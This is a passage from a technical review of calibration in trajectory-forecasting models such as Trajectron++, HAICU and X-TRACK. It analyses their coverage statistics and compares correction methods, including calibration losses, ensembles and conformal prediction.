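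### Coverage for particles, pedestrians and cars

The first test used three simulated charged particles, for which the researchers could set the state uncertainty. The corrected model's coverage was above the ideal at every horizon, by 13 percentage points at 0.2 seconds and 5 points at 0.8 seconds. The original model's coverage was 17 points below the ideal at 0.8 seconds. A version trained only on large covariances also made suitably narrow forecasts when given small ones, so the network uses the new input.

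A calibrated two-sigma region would contain 86 per cent of true positions. On the ETH and UCY pedestrian data, the region predicted by Trajectron++ contained 57 per cent after 1.2 seconds and 27 per cent after 4.8 seconds. A corrected version of the model raised the 4.8-second figure to 68 per cent, and the correction increased the average final error only from 1.13 to 1.16 m.

The researchers ran two versions of the test for vehicles on nuScenes. In one, a Kalman filter tracked the hand-labelled positions. In the other, the CenterPoint detector and the AB3DMOT tracker produced tracks from raw laser data, and the models were also trained on those tracks. The table gives coverage one second ahead, computed from the reported ΔESV values.

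| Forecasts 1 s ahead | One sigma | Two sigma | Three sigma | Final error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ideal | 39% | 86% | 99% | |
| *Labelled positions* | | | | |
| Trajectron++ | 20% | 38% | 46% | 0.46 m |
| Distance term only | 84% | 98% | 100% | 0.69 m |
| Both terms | 36% | 49% | 52% | 0.45 m |
| *Detector and tracker* | | | | |
| Trajectron++ | 4% | 13% | 18% | 1.02 m |
| Distance term only | 75% | 97% | 100% | 1.00 m |
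| Both terms | 35% | 51% | 61% | 0.78 m |

The three-sigma region of Trajectron++ should miss one car in ninety, but it missed more than half with clean tracks and more than four in five with a real detector. With the correction, it still missed about half with clean tracks and four in ten with the detector. The correction did not reduce accuracy, and with the detector it lowered the final error after 3 seconds from 3.66 to 3.09 m. The model trained only on the distance was underconfident, as expected from the formula.

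A simple lack of noisy training data does not easily explain the detector result. The models were trained on tracks that contained the detector's errors, and log-likelihood training should have led them to predict a larger σ. One possible explanation is that CenterPoint makes smaller errors on the scenes it was trained on than on new ones, so the models' training tracks were cleaner than their test tracks. The study did not check this.

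The Trajectron++ model in this study was also not very accurate. Its final errors at one, two and three seconds were 0.46, 1.20 and 2.34 m, close to what Westerhout and colleagues got when they retrained the model and worse than the published errors for a constant-velocity model. The coverage figures may not apply to a better-trained version with a map. The leaked future positions probably did not affect these figures, since a model with access to those positions should have an error much smaller than 0.46 m at one second.

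### Misses far outside the ellipse

If every σ were too small by the same factor s, a single number would explain the coverage at all three levels. Solving the coverage formula for s gives

$$s_i = \frac{i}{\sqrt{-2\ln(1-c_i)}},$$

where $c_i$ is the observed coverage at i sigma. The three values should agree, and for most of the models they clearly don't.

| Ratio of error to predicted sigma, implied by | One sigma | Two sigma | Three sigma |
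|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, labelled positions | 1.5 | 2.0 | 2.7 |
| Both terms, labelled positions | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.5 |
| Trajectron++, detector | 3.4 | 3.7 | 4.8 |
| Both terms, detector | 1.1 | 1.7 | 2.2 |

With clean tracks, the one-sigma coverage of Trajectron++ suggests that its errors are 1.5 times as large as the predicted σ. If so, 87 per cent of cars would have been within three sigma of the prediction, but only 46 per cent were.

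The corrected model shows the pattern most clearly. With clean tracks, 36 per cent of cars were within one sigma, 13 per cent between one and two, only 2 per cent between two and three, and 48 per cent beyond three. Roughly half of the cars had errors of about 0.7σ, so the forecast was too wide for them, and it missed the other half altogether. The model was therefore underconfident about many cars but still badly overconfident on average.

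The error is close to uniform only in the detector figures for Trajectron++, where σ is too small by a factor of three to five. Noise that affects every input would cause such an error.

The researchers do not say which cars were far outside the predicted ellipses, but they describe nuScenes forecasts in which the first few ellipses are almost invisible and later ones cover several lanes or even several roads. At one second, the ellipses are so small that a modest error is already many standard deviations.

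### Giving the forecaster class probabilities

A tracker can also be wrong about what kind of road user it is following. *Heterogeneous-Agent Trajectory Forecasting Incorporating Class Uncertainty* (Ivanovic, Lee and colleagues, 2021) shows Trajectron++ forecasts for the same car when it is labelled as a car and when it is labelled as a pedestrian. With the wrong label, the predicted spread suddenly grows, and the ego vehicle's plan changes with it. In the Lyft Level 5 driving data, the most likely class changes during the recording for 2.1 per cent of road users. Smoothing over half a second removed only 1 to 3 per cent of these switches.

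The HAICU model adds the probability of every class to each road user's state. For example, a road user might be 60 per cent likely to be a car and 40 per cent likely to be a motorcycle. Trajectron++ has separate weights for each class, which is impossible when the class is uncertain, so HAICU uses one network for all road users. It also models each one's motion as a single integrator, because a motion model for cars would be too restrictive for pedestrians.

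The class probabilities in the Lyft data are nearly always 0 or 1, so the HAICU paper introduced its own dataset, PUP. It has 1,637 ten-second scenes from Tokyo, with unfiltered class probabilities from a working perception system. On three-second forecasts, the average NLL was 0.04 for Trajectron++, −0.35 for HAICU, and −0.23 for a version of HAICU that received only the most likely class. About two-thirds of the gain therefore came from sharing one network, and one-third from the class probabilities. None of the scores listed in the paper measures calibration.

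### Trajectron++ and HAICU on PUP and nuPlan

To fill that gap, Shah and colleagues trained both models on PUP and tested them on PUP and nuPlan. HAICU loses its main advantage on nuPlan because that dataset has no class probabilities. The table also includes their constant-velocity baseline, which has a fixed spread.

| Test | ECE: Trajectron++ | ECE: HAICU | ECE: constant velocity | NLL: Trajectron++ | NLL: HAICU | NLL: constant velocity |
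|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PUP, 3 s | 0.16 | 0.20 | 0.14 | −1.14 | −1.48 | 199 |
| PUP, 8 s | 0.16 | 0.14 | 0.18 | 3.20 | 1.72 | 3,155 |
| nuPlan, 3 s | 0.17 | 0.19 | 0.08 | −1.50 | −1.68 | 40 |
| nuPlan, 8 s | 0.13 | 0.13 | 0.14 | 3.29 | 1.95 | 1,720 |

HAICU had a better NLL than Trajectron++ in all four tests, but a better ECE in only one, PUP at 8 seconds. The researchers describe HAICU as better calibrated on PUP, but its ECE there was worse at 3 seconds. The NLL gains must come partly from sharper forecasts. At 8 seconds on nuPlan, a typical HAICU component covered about a sixth of the area of a Trajectron++ component.

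In both three-second tests, the constant-velocity baseline had the best ECE and by far the worst NLL.

The ECE measures the size of a model's miscalibration but not its direction. On Shah and colleagues' scale, a value of 0.16 fits errors of 0.61σ, which is underconfidence, and errors of 1.63σ, which is overconfidence, equally well. The ECE therefore doesn't establish their conclusion that both learned models are "systematically underconfident from the start", which they base on how little it changes with the horizon. They also argue indirectly from a simulation in which HAICU's planner scored best when they shrank the predicted covariances to a third, but the improvement was about the size of its margin of error.

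Their table contains a better clue, because it also lists the average entropy of the Gaussian components. The average NLL of a calibrated mixture equals its average entropy, which can't be lower than the probability-weighted average entropy of its components. In all four tests and for both models, the NLL was 0.75 to 1.32 lower than the listed component average. This suggests that the true positions were more concentrated than the forecasts, as the authors also concluded. But they don't say that they weighted the components by probability. If they didn't, wide components with almost no weight could raise the average and produce the same gap in a calibrated model.

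The two models may well also err in opposite directions, one underconfident and the other overconfident. At 8 seconds on nuPlan, HAICU's standard deviations (σ) were typically 2.5 times smaller than those of Trajectron++, while its best-of-five error was 21 per cent larger. Relative to σ, HAICU's errors were therefore about three times as large as those of Trajectron++. Yet both models have an ECE of 0.13, which corresponds to errors of either 0.68σ or 1.47σ. This comparison is rough because a few fast cars dominate the average error, while the many slow ones dominate the average entropy.

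### Why the verdicts differ

Estimates of the size of the miscalibration are similar. For Trajectron++ on nuScenes, drawing a line through the three coverage values gives an ECE of about 0.18 one second ahead and 0.15 three seconds ahead, using Shah and colleagues' method. They report 0.16 and 0.17 for their three-second tests. The results differ only in the direction of the miscalibration, and Shah and colleagues did not publish the signed curve that would show it.

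Calibration curves can be misread because some papers reverse the usual labels. In an ordinary reliability diagram, the area below the diagonal means overconfidence. Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone, whose ECE Shah and colleagues adopt, label that area underconfidence. Mészáros and colleagues, two of whom helped improve the code for that ECE, read their own curves the same way. The reversed labels make sense if the code ranks positions from least to most likely. They are probably correct, because they imply that Trajectron++ is overconfident on pedestrians, which agrees with the coverage measurements. A reader who took such a curve for an ordinary reliability diagram would reach the opposite conclusion. Shah and colleagues may have made this mistake, but there is no evidence that they did.

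The nuScenes study counts how many actual positions fall inside the "level set of the predicted distribution" and compares the count with the one expected for a single Gaussian. It does not explain how it applies this test to a mixture of 25 Gaussians. If the researchers tested only the most probable Gaussian, as Postnikov and colleagues did, coverage would fall short by the same factor at every sigma level, even for a perfect forecast. For Trajectron++ with clean tracks, coverage one second ahead was 52, 44 and 46 per cent of the ideal at one, two and three sigma, which is close to constant. Testing only the most probable Gaussian would give roughly these numbers if half of the cars followed that mode.

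The NLLs support the same conclusion. With the detector, 79 per cent of cars were outside the three-sigma region after 3 seconds, and the average error was 3.66 m. A car that far from the mean of a round Gaussian and outside its three-sigma circle has an NLL of at least 6.7. Yet the reported average was −0.01, better than the corrected model's 0.57. Either many cars barely moved, or the NLL was computed from the whole mixture and the coverage from only part of it. The second possibility would also explain why the model with much worse coverage had the better NLL. But it can't by itself explain the 18 per cent coverage with the detector, unless the most likely mode was wrong four times in five.

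On nuScenes, overconfidence eased slowly as the forecast horizon grew, with three-sigma coverage rising from 46 per cent at one second to 53 per cent at three. That is too slow to turn into underconfidence within the three seconds that both studies cover. It might by 8 seconds, but Shah and colleagues also describe short-horizon forecasts as underconfident. For pedestrians, coverage fell as the horizon grew, so the trend is not general.

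The data is the explanation with the most direct support. Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone trained and tested Trajectron++ on pedestrians and on Lyft vehicles, and the same measure showed it was overconfident for pedestrians and underconfident for Lyft vehicles. The architecture therefore does not determine whether forecasts are too narrow or too wide. It is less clear which property of the data does. Lyft has 170,000 scenes and nuScenes has 1,000, so overfitting could explain narrow forecasts on nuScenes, but PUP contains even fewer hours of driving than nuScenes.

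The drop from 46 to 18 per cent coverage shows that track quality matters a great deal, but Shah and colleagues do not vary it. The length of the time step may also affect calibration. PUP has ten positions per second, and HAICU originally predicted at that rate, but the new tests used steps of 0.3 and 0.8 seconds. With the same velocity σ, a single integrator produces 1.7 times as much position spread with 0.3-second steps as with 0.1-second ones, and 2.8 times as much with 0.8-second steps. If the researchers didn't retrain HAICU for the longer steps, this alone could make it underconfident. They do not say which step length they used for training.

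*CCTR*, by Cao, Chen and colleagues, tested other forecasters on 10,000 scenes from the Argoverse driving dataset, but its calibration measure, as printed, cannot show that these models are overconfident. The measure counts a position as covered at level p only if both coordinates are below their own p-quantiles. For a perfect forecast with independent errors, that happens with probability p², not p, so even a perfect forecast would appear overconfident, with an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.167 and a largest gap of 0.25 between p and the measured coverage. The tested models' calibration curves were all on the overconfident side, with ECEs between 0.149 and 0.157 and largest gaps of about 0.22.

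The same problem affects their finding that the ECE rises with speed, acceleration and forecast horizon. They also report that 14 per cent of individual predictions were underconfident, and conclude that one scaling factor cannot suit every car. The nuScenes coverages support that conclusion better than their own curves do. On motorways, the covariances in *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction* also missed their nominal 95 per cent coverage before correction.

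### After a change of city or dataset

All the coverage figures for nuScenes come from the cities where the model was trained. Road layouts and driving habits are different in a new city, so the model's errors there may differ in size.

Ivanovic, Harrison and Pavone designed a variant of Trajectron++ for this case. The weights w of its last layer are uncertain and have a mean and a covariance S. If Φ stands for the features that the network computes from the scene, the covariance of the first predicted step is

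$$P = \Phi S \Phi^{\top} + \Sigma_\varepsilon.$$

The first term is epistemic uncertainty and the second is aleatoric. After each observed step, the model updates the weights as a Kalman filter would, which shrinks S. It learns less from steps where $\Sigma_\varepsilon$ is large, because an unpredictable driver reveals little about the city. Multimodality comes from sampling step by step instead of from the latent variable z.

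One study moved the model from nuScenes to Lyft, which records positions five times as often and, unlike nuScenes, marks lanes through junctions. At first the forecasts were wide and overshot the true path. In one example, the model adjusted within one second of observing a car and narrowed its forecasts around the car's path. Calibration improved steadily when the model could also learn from stored Lyft data. Ordinary fine-tuning, which continues training the whole network on the new data, also reduced errors but changed calibration unpredictably.

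Fine-tuning did more obvious harm in the transfer from one pedestrian scene, Zara 1, to another, Hotel. The network was well calibrated at first but became less so as it overfitted the new examples. A standard Trajectron++ trained on Hotel itself was also poorly calibrated, so training on data from the target scene is not enough to ensure good calibration.

A forecaster can become more accurate while its calibration gets worse. *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors* reports a test of DSTIGCN, a pedestrian forecaster with Gaussian outputs, on the ETH scene. Training on three other datasets instead of the small ETH set reduced the average displacement error from 1.14 to 0.93 m, but the average gap between observed and ideal coverage grew from 0.157 to 0.274. With a loss designed for calibration, the gap was smaller in both cases but still grew, from 0.060 to 0.183.

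In *Uncertainty-Aware Trajectory Prediction via Rule-Regularized Heteroscedastic Deep Classification*, Manas, Schlauch and colleagues (2025) split nuScenes by city into Boston, where traffic keeps right, and Singapore, where it keeps left. Their model, SHIFT, selects from 415 fixed paths and is trained on traffic rules, such as stopping at red lights, before it is trained on real driving. It also estimates epistemic uncertainty.

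| Tested in | Trained in | NLL | Rank of the true path | Final error of the likeliest path |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Boston | Boston | 3.19 | 12.2 | 9.6 m |
| Boston | Singapore | 3.54 | 17.6 | 11.2 m |
| Singapore | Singapore | 3.23 | 12.5 | 9.5 m |
| Singapore | Boston | 3.47 | 16.6 | 10.1 m |

Training on data from the other city reduced the probability that SHIFT gave to the true path by about 30 per cent in Boston and 21 per cent in Singapore. The reduction was about as large for a version without the rules. The paper uses the NLL and the rank as measures of calibration, but both also get worse when a model is simply less accurate. It reports an ECE of 0.02 for the full dataset and none for the tests between cities, so it is unknown whether SHIFT stays calibrated in a new city.

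In *ControlledShifts*, Navarro, Ortega-Kral and colleagues (2026) created shifts within a single dataset by withholding unusual scenes from training. They made three splits of about 45,000 Waymo scenes. One withholds scenes with many irrelevant road users, another withholds scenes with high collision risk, and the third withholds scenes with unusual road layouts. In the first split, they also deleted the irrelevant road users from the test scenes, as Roelofs and colleagues had done. The average final error of the best of six paths rose by 21 per cent, compared with less than 1 per cent for a random split.

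One of their five scores, the Brier-FDE, uses the predicted probabilities. It conventionally adds (1 − p)² to the final error of the best path, where p is the probability the model gave that path. For Wayformer, this addition rose from 0.48 to 0.54 in the first split, so the model gave its best path less probability in the unfamiliar scenes. A calibrated model should also give it less if those scenes are harder to predict. None of the five scores compares the predicted probabilities with how often the paths occurred.

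## Correcting the predicted uncertainty

The same architecture can give forecasts that are too narrow on one dataset and too wide on another, so a correction must be able to widen or narrow them. Some researchers change the training loss, as Ivanovic, Lin and colleagues did with the tracker's covariance. Others estimate the uncertainty due to what the network has not learned and add it to the forecast, or use held-out data to adjust the width of the forecasts without changing the network.

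### Losses aimed at calibration

If a Gaussian forecast is calibrated, its squared Mahalanobis distances d² follow the chi-squared distribution. Cheraghi Pouria, Golchoubian and Driggs-Campbell train on this property directly in *Rethinking Gaussian Trajectory Predictors*. At each future time step they collect d² for all pedestrians, smooth the values so that gradients can pass through, and add them up into a cumulative curve $\hat F$. Their loss is

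$$\mathcal{L} = \frac{\beta}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k}\big|\hat F(c_j) - (1 - e^{-c_j/2})\big| + \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^{N}\lVert \mu_i - y_i\rVert,$$

where the $c_j$ are evenly spaced points between zero and the largest distance. The first term compares the curve with the chi-squared curve, and the second keeps the predicted means close to the true positions.

An earlier loss added the Mahalanobis distance to the negative log-likelihood (NLL) as a penalty. This penalty pushes the distance towards zero, but the squared distance, d², averages 2 in a calibrated forecast. If the penalty doubles the weight of d² in the NLL, the σ that minimises the loss is 41 per cent too large. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues trained Social-LSTM, an early pedestrian forecaster with one Gaussian per step, in all three ways. The table gives ΔESV, the observed minus the ideal coverage, averaged over four pedestrian scenes.

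| Training loss | One sigma | Two sigma | Three sigma | Average error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| NLL | +0.15 | −0.08 | −0.10 | 0.95 m |
| NLL with distance penalty | +0.35 | +0.06 | −0.03 | 1.27 m |
| Chi-squared matching | +0.09 | −0.03 | −0.05 | 0.77 m |

When trained with the NLL, the model is underconfident at one sigma and overconfident at three. Its errors have heavier tails than a Gaussian, and no single scale factor can correct both the underconfidence and the overconfidence. The new loss roughly halves most of the calibration gaps but doesn't change their signs.

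Across four architectures and four scenes, the new loss improved calibration in 15 of 16 comparisons. The average position error fell in six, rose in nine and stayed the same in one. Most of the increases were a few centimetres, but the error of one model, DSTIGCN, rose from 1.14 to 3.25 m on the small ETH scene. Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues also tested the forecasts in a planner that steered a simulated robot through the recorded crowds. The robot reached its goal more often in ten comparisons and less often in five, and it usually took longer. ETH has only 44 trials, built from 11 crowds with four routes each, so the rise in its success rate from 77 to 91 per cent represents only six more successes.

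Because the loss pools all pedestrians, it can miss miscalibration in particular kinds of scene. If everyone in quiet scenes ended up inside the 50 per cent ellipse and everyone in busy scenes outside it, the pooled distances could still match the chi-squared curve exactly. Outliers also weaken the loss, because the points $c_j$ extend to the largest distance in the batch. A single pedestrian with a d² of 400 leaves only one point in forty below 10, where nearly all of the chi-squared distribution lies. The method needs a single Gaussian per step, and its developers leave mixtures to future work.

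Kose, Krishnan and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Multimodal Trajectory Prediction via Error Aligned Uncertainty Optimization*, aim for something different: uncertainty should be high in the cases where the error is high. They call a forecast accurate if its average error is below 1.6 m, and certain if its log-likelihood score is above a threshold. Their extra loss term is

$$-\log\frac{n_{\text{accurate, certain}} + n_{\text{inaccurate, uncertain}}}{n_{\text{all}}},$$

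with smooth weights in place of the counts. On Shifts, a dataset of 600,000 driving scenes from six places, the correlation between uncertainty and error rose from 0.482 to 0.565 for one baseline. With the plain version of the loss, that baseline's average error, weighted by confidence, rose from 1.48 to 1.88 m. Tripling the weight of the accurate and certain forecasts brought it down to 1.46 m.

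Kose and colleagues measured only the ranking of forecasts, although they call the resulting models well calibrated. Halving every predicted σ would add the same constant to every log-likelihood and leave the correlation at 0.565. A planner could use such a score to identify doubtful forecasts, but not to decide how much room to leave around a car.

Cao and colleagues' CCTR method combines a loss term with a correction after training. The loss term is the distance between the squared errors in the two coordinates and the predicted variances. With only one coordinate, this is an absolute difference, which is smallest on average when the variance equals the median squared error rather than the mean. Minimizing this term alone would make σ a third too small for Gaussian errors, but the loss also includes the NLL, which pushes σ up.

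The second stage of CCTR can correct miscalibration that remains after the first. A small network takes overhead images of the scene, together with each car's speed, acceleration, distance to the nearest car and number of neighbours. It outputs a separate scale factor for each forecast, coordinate and time step. It learns these factors by minimising the NLL of the rescaled forecasts on validation data.

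For a recurrent forecaster on Argoverse, the expected calibration error (ECE) fell from 0.157 to 0.134. However, this version of ECE is flawed because a perfect forecast with independent errors scores 0.167, while one with a spread 50 per cent too large gets a lower error of about 0.14. The improvement may therefore come from forecasts that have become too wide.

### Ensembles and dropout

A network trained by likelihood alone outputs mainly aleatoric uncertainty. A deep ensemble estimates the epistemic part by training several networks from different random starting weights and comparing their predictions. Monte Carlo dropout compares repeated runs of one network, with a random selection of its units switched off on each run. If the predictions differ, the training data are probably too limited to determine the answer.

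When network m predicts a mean $\mu_m$ and a covariance $\Sigma_m$, the total covariance over M networks is

$$\Sigma_{\text{total}} = \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m \Sigma_m}_{\text{aleatoric}} + \underbrace{\frac1M\sum_m(\mu_m-\bar\mu)(\mu_m-\bar\mu)^\top}_{\text{epistemic}}.$$

Suppose five networks predict that a car will be 30, 31, 32, 33 and 34 m ahead, each with a standard deviation of 2 m. The aleatoric variance is 4 m² and the epistemic variance is 2 m², so the total standard deviation is 2.4 m.

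This formula reduces the forecast to one ellipse. If three networks predict that the car at the example junction goes straight and two predict a right turn, the centre of the ellipse is off the road again. Keeping each network's mixture and averaging the densities avoids this. Neither method corrects errors that all the networks share. If the training data contain no U-turns, all the networks will probably predict that the car won't make one.

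Kose and colleagues also tested an ensemble of three baseline networks on Shifts. They ranked forecasts by uncertainty, removed the most uncertain ones step by step and measured the area under the curve of remaining error. The ensemble reduced this area from 0.416 to 0.384. Their loss alone reduced it to 0.330, and combining the two reduced it to 0.308.

An ensemble of five costs five times as much computation as one network. Hossain, Teusch and Müller (2026), in *SPARC*, avoid this by treating only the last layer's weights as uncertain. They multiply the predicted covariance by

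$$\kappa = 1 + \phi^\top\Lambda^{-1}\phi, \qquad \Lambda = \lambda_0 I + \sum_i \phi_i\phi_i^\top,$$

where φ is the vector of features that the network computes for the new case and the $\phi_i$ are those from training. With $\lambda_0 = 1$, a feature vector of length one that points in an entirely new direction doubles the variance. If ten such vectors in training pointed the same way, κ is only 1.09. Hossain and colleagues tested this on human body poses, where the tenth of cases with the highest κ had errors 1.79 times the average.

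*Unravelling uncertainty in trajectory prediction* (2024) uses aleatoric uncertainty to estimate a lower limit on the prediction error, and epistemic uncertainty to find rare cases that call for more recordings. It also finds that a model needs information about how driving changes with speed to transfer from slow to fast traffic.

In *Uncertainty-Aware Optimization for Physics-Aware Highway Trajectory Prediction*, Chugh and Dorn test both ensembles and dropout on vehicles. Their forecaster, X-TRACK, resembles Trajectron++ without the latent variable. A recurrent network encodes each vehicle's last 3 seconds, and graph attention brings in the neighbours. For each step of the next 5 seconds, the decoder returns a single Gaussian over acceleration and another over turning rate. X-TRACK samples 16 control sequences from each dropout run or ensemble member, runs each through a kinematic model,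 and computes the mean and covariance of the resulting positions. Twenty dropout runs give 320 paths, and an ensemble of five gives 80.

Sixteen paths are too few to separate epistemic from aleatoric variance precisely. Even if all the networks agreed, their sample means would differ by chance, which would inflate the epistemic term by about 5 per cent of the aleatoric variance. The total variance is hardly affected.

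On highD, the ensemble reduced the average error of the original X-TRACK from 0.56 to 0.44 m and the final error from 1.76 to 1.49 m. Dropout barely changed either error (0.54 and 1.79 m). The ensemble's members differ slightly in architecture. In a separate test without the aleatoric part, an ensemble of mixed architectures had a final error of 1.72 m, compared with 1.85 m for five networks of the same design. Some members of the mixed ensemble are also larger, so variety may not be the only reason for its lower error.

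### One scale factor

The simplest correction after training multiplies every covariance by the same number. For two-dimensional Gaussians, the factor that minimises the NLL on N held-out cases is

$$c^2 = \frac{1}{2N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} d_i^2,$$

half the average squared Mahalanobis distance. This works well if every σ is wrong by the same proportion.

If the errors are half as large as predicted in half of the scenes (the easy ones) and twice as large in the other half (the difficult ones), the factor c² is 2.1 and every σ grows by 46 per cent. Overall coverage of the 95 per cent region rises from 76 to 90 per cent. In the difficult scenes it rises from 53 to 80 per cent, which is still too low. The forecasts for the easy scenes were already twice as wide as they should be, and they become almost three times as wide.

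Cao and colleagues found that a global factor reduced the ECE of their recurrent forecaster only from 0.157 to 0.154, though their measure makes that change hard to interpret.

### Split conformal prediction

Unlike scaling by the NLL, split conformal prediction guarantees coverage, and it does so without assuming anything about the shape of the errors. It applies a trained, frozen forecaster to a calibration set of n recordings not used in training, and scores each recording by how far the forecast was from the truth. Scoring by Mahalanobis distance gives elliptical regions, and scoring by Euclidean distance gives circular ones.

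For a target coverage of 1 − α, the threshold q is the score with rank

$$k = \lceil (n+1)(1-\alpha)\rceil$$

when the scores are in ascending order. The brackets mean rounding up. Chugh and Dorn have 685 calibration cases and a target of 95 per cent. Since 686 × 0.95 = 651.7, their threshold is the 652nd smallest score. The corrected region for a new forecast is

$$\{\,p : (p-\mu)^\top\Sigma^{-1}(p-\mu) \le q^2\,\}.$$

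The proof is by counting. If the new case is exchangeable with the calibration cases, meaning that all orders of the 686 cases are equally likely, its score is equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 686. The chance that it is among the lowest 652 is 652/686, or 95.04 per cent. This coverage does not depend on how good the forecaster is, but a worse forecaster needs larger regions to achieve it.

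This result averages coverage over calibration sets as well as new cases. For about 95 per cent of calibration sets of 685 cases, the true coverage will be between 93.3 and 96.5 per cent. Long, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *A Unified Perspective on Conformal Prediction and Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Optimization*, measured this effect on image classification with 1,000 calibration images and a target of 90 per cent. Coverage averaged 90.1 per cent over many calibration sets, but only 55 per cent of the sets reached the target. Taking a higher-ranked score makes a set more likely to reach the target. With 685 cases, taking the 661st score instead of the 652nd gives at least 95 per cent coverage for about 19 calibration sets in 20.

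Cheraghi Pouria and colleagues object that trajectory datasets are often too small to set data aside for calibration, and that the correction does not improve the forecast itself. Chugh and Dorn needed only 5 per cent of their data for calibration, so the calibration set can be small. The second objection is correct, as their results illustrate.

### X-TRACK before and after correction

Chugh and Dorn computed a separate threshold for each time step because errors grow with the horizon. They also tried scaling the variances first, but this made almost no difference. Doubling every σ at a given step halves both the scores and the threshold at that step, so the region stays the same.

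| highD, forecasts up to 5 s | X-TRACK with dropout | X-TRACK ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| NLL before correction | 0.47 | 0.51 |
| ECE before correction | 0.17 | 0.12 |
| Coverage after correction, target 95% | 95.7% | 95.4% |
| Average width of the corrected region | 2.61 m | 2.11 m |
| ECE after correction | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Both versions reach the target, but the ensemble does so with regions that are 19 per cent narrower. cVMDx, a diffusion model in the same comparison, had an even lower ECE of 0.10 before correction but a very poor NLL of 11.3. The constant-velocity baseline on nuPlan also combined a good ECE with a very poor likelihood.

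It is less clear whether the forecasts were overconfident or underconfident before correction. The paper gives raw coverage "at 95%" as 67.5 per cent with dropout and 62.0 per cent for the ensemble, which would be severe overconfidence. But its calibration curves lie above the diagonal at most levels, which means underconfidence. For the mixed ensemble without the aleatoric part, the paper reports coverage of 42.4 per cent and an expected calibration error (ECE) of 0.08. If only 42.4 per cent of positions were inside the 95 per cent region, the ECE would have to be at least 0.16. The coverages fit better if they describe the one-sigma ellipse, which should contain 39 per cent of positions. The raw forecasts would then be mostly too wide. However, this explanation conflicts with the published region widths, which are too large for one-sigma ellipses with the stated variances.

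An ECE of 0.11 after correction is surprisingly high for a method that has just reached its target. Chugh and Dorn do not explain how they calculated it. If it covers the same 19 levels as before and the 95 per cent level is almost exact, the other levels are off by about 12 percentage points on average.

Heavy tails can produce this result. In the earlier example, errors are half as large as predicted in half of the scenes and twice as large in the rest. The threshold for 95 per cent coverage is 4.3 standard deviations, compared with 2.4 for a Gaussian, so the correction widens every ellipse by 75 per cent. The nominal 50 per cent region then contains 71 per cent of cars, up from 55 per cent. Someone who needs several coverage levels can compute a threshold for each from the same scores, but the corrected forecast is then a set of nested regions rather than a Gaussian.

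### Rare manoeuvres

Conformal prediction guarantees coverage only on average over cases like those in the calibration set, so its regions can miss most rare manoeuvres and still meet the guarantee. *Local Conformal Calibration of Dynamics Uncertainty from Semantic Images* (Marques and Berenson, 2026) cites a proof that no method can use a finite calibration set to guarantee coverage for every individual input, unless its regions cover everything.

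To get a guarantee for each of several groups, one can divide the calibration cases by what is known when the forecast is made and compute a threshold for each group. Marques and Berenson apply this to a robot's own motion. They use a decision tree to learn the groups from the robot's speed, its intended action and its camera images, then compute the thresholds from a separate part of the calibration data. The predicted range of outcomes can then be wider for a robot approaching ice than for one on dry ground.

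*Scenario-aware Uncertainty Quantification for Trajectory Prediction with Statistical Guarantees* (2025) groups forecasts for other vehicles by driving scenario, such as following a slow vehicle or standing still. It takes forecasts from GameFormer, which predicts several possible paths, and builds intervals around them along and across the lane. It scores these intervals by joint coverage and area.

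Small groups give unstable thresholds. If 34 of 685 calibration cases are vehicles drifting towards the lane marking, the 95 per cent threshold for that group is its largest score. One unusual driver then determines the region for all drifting vehicles, and the true coverage could plausibly be anything from 92 to almost 100 per cent. With fewer than 19 cases, no finite threshold can guarantee 95 per cent coverage.

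Coverage can rise when the kind of traffic changes. *Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* (2026) divides nuScenes by speed and aims for 90 per cent coverage. Coverage was 89.7 per cent within the speed range used for calibration and 99.8 per cent outside it. The second figure satisfies the guarantee, but the predicted regions miss one case in 500 instead of one in ten, so they are probably much larger than necessary.

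### Several modes

At the junction, a single ellipse that covers both the road ahead and the side street also covers the corner between them. A conformal score based on the mixture avoids this because the resulting region can consist of two separate patches. The level from Hetzel and colleagues' sampling method can serve as that score. If the threshold is 0.98, the corrected 95 per cent region is the forecast's own 98 per cent region.

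*Hybrid Probabilistic Zonotopes for Identifiable and Refinable Predictive Uncertainty* compares three kinds of region with about 90 per cent coverage: a single box, a union of regions from an ordinary Gaussian mixture, and a union of regions that it builds for each mode. On Argoverse 2, its own regions had a volume 16 orders of magnitude smaller than the single box. Such ratios look large because the volumes are in 24 dimensions, where tripling every side of a box increases its volume by 11 orders of magnitude. The method's regions were also smaller than the single box in all the pedestrian scenes for which the comparison gives a figure, but at Hotel the ordinary mixture's regions were 3.5 orders of magnitude smaller than the method's.

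*Multi-Variable Conformal Prediction* (2026) tests circular, elliptical and multi-part prediction regions for a vehicle at an intersection. In 500 runs with 2,000 calibration cases each, coverage never fell below 95.4 per cent, against a target of 95. The same generator produced the calibration and test cases, so exchangeability held by design.

A prediction region made up of several patches can still omit a rare mode. If 4 per cent of cars turn into the side street, a 95 per cent region can leave the street out entirely and still reach its target coverage. If the model gives the turn too little probability, the patch covering the side street will be removed first, because the conformal threshold changes only how far down the model's ranking of positions the region extends.

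### Whole paths

Chugh and Dorn's thresholds guarantee coverage at each time step but not over a whole path. Covering whole paths by splitting the permitted miss rate equally across 25 steps would require 99.8 per cent coverage at each step. With 685 calibration cases, each step's threshold would then be its largest calibration score.

A better method gives each path a single score, found by dividing the Mahalanobis distance at each step by a typical value for that step and taking the largest ratio. The 652nd smallest of the 685 calibration scores sets the size of the regions, which together contain a complete new path with 95 per cent probability. This method accounts for the actual overlap between misses at different steps, because a path that strays at five steps in a row counts as one miss. The typical values must come from other data, such as the training set, or the calibration scores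 would no longer be exchangeable with the new path's score.

The drawback is that the moment that is hardest to predict determines the size of the regions at all other moments. If nearly all large ratios occur in the fifth second, the regions for the first second grow too. *Conformalized Adaptive Forecasting of Heterogeneous Trajectories* (2024) addresses the related problem that some trajectories are much harder to predict than others.

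### When the ego vehicle changes the traffic

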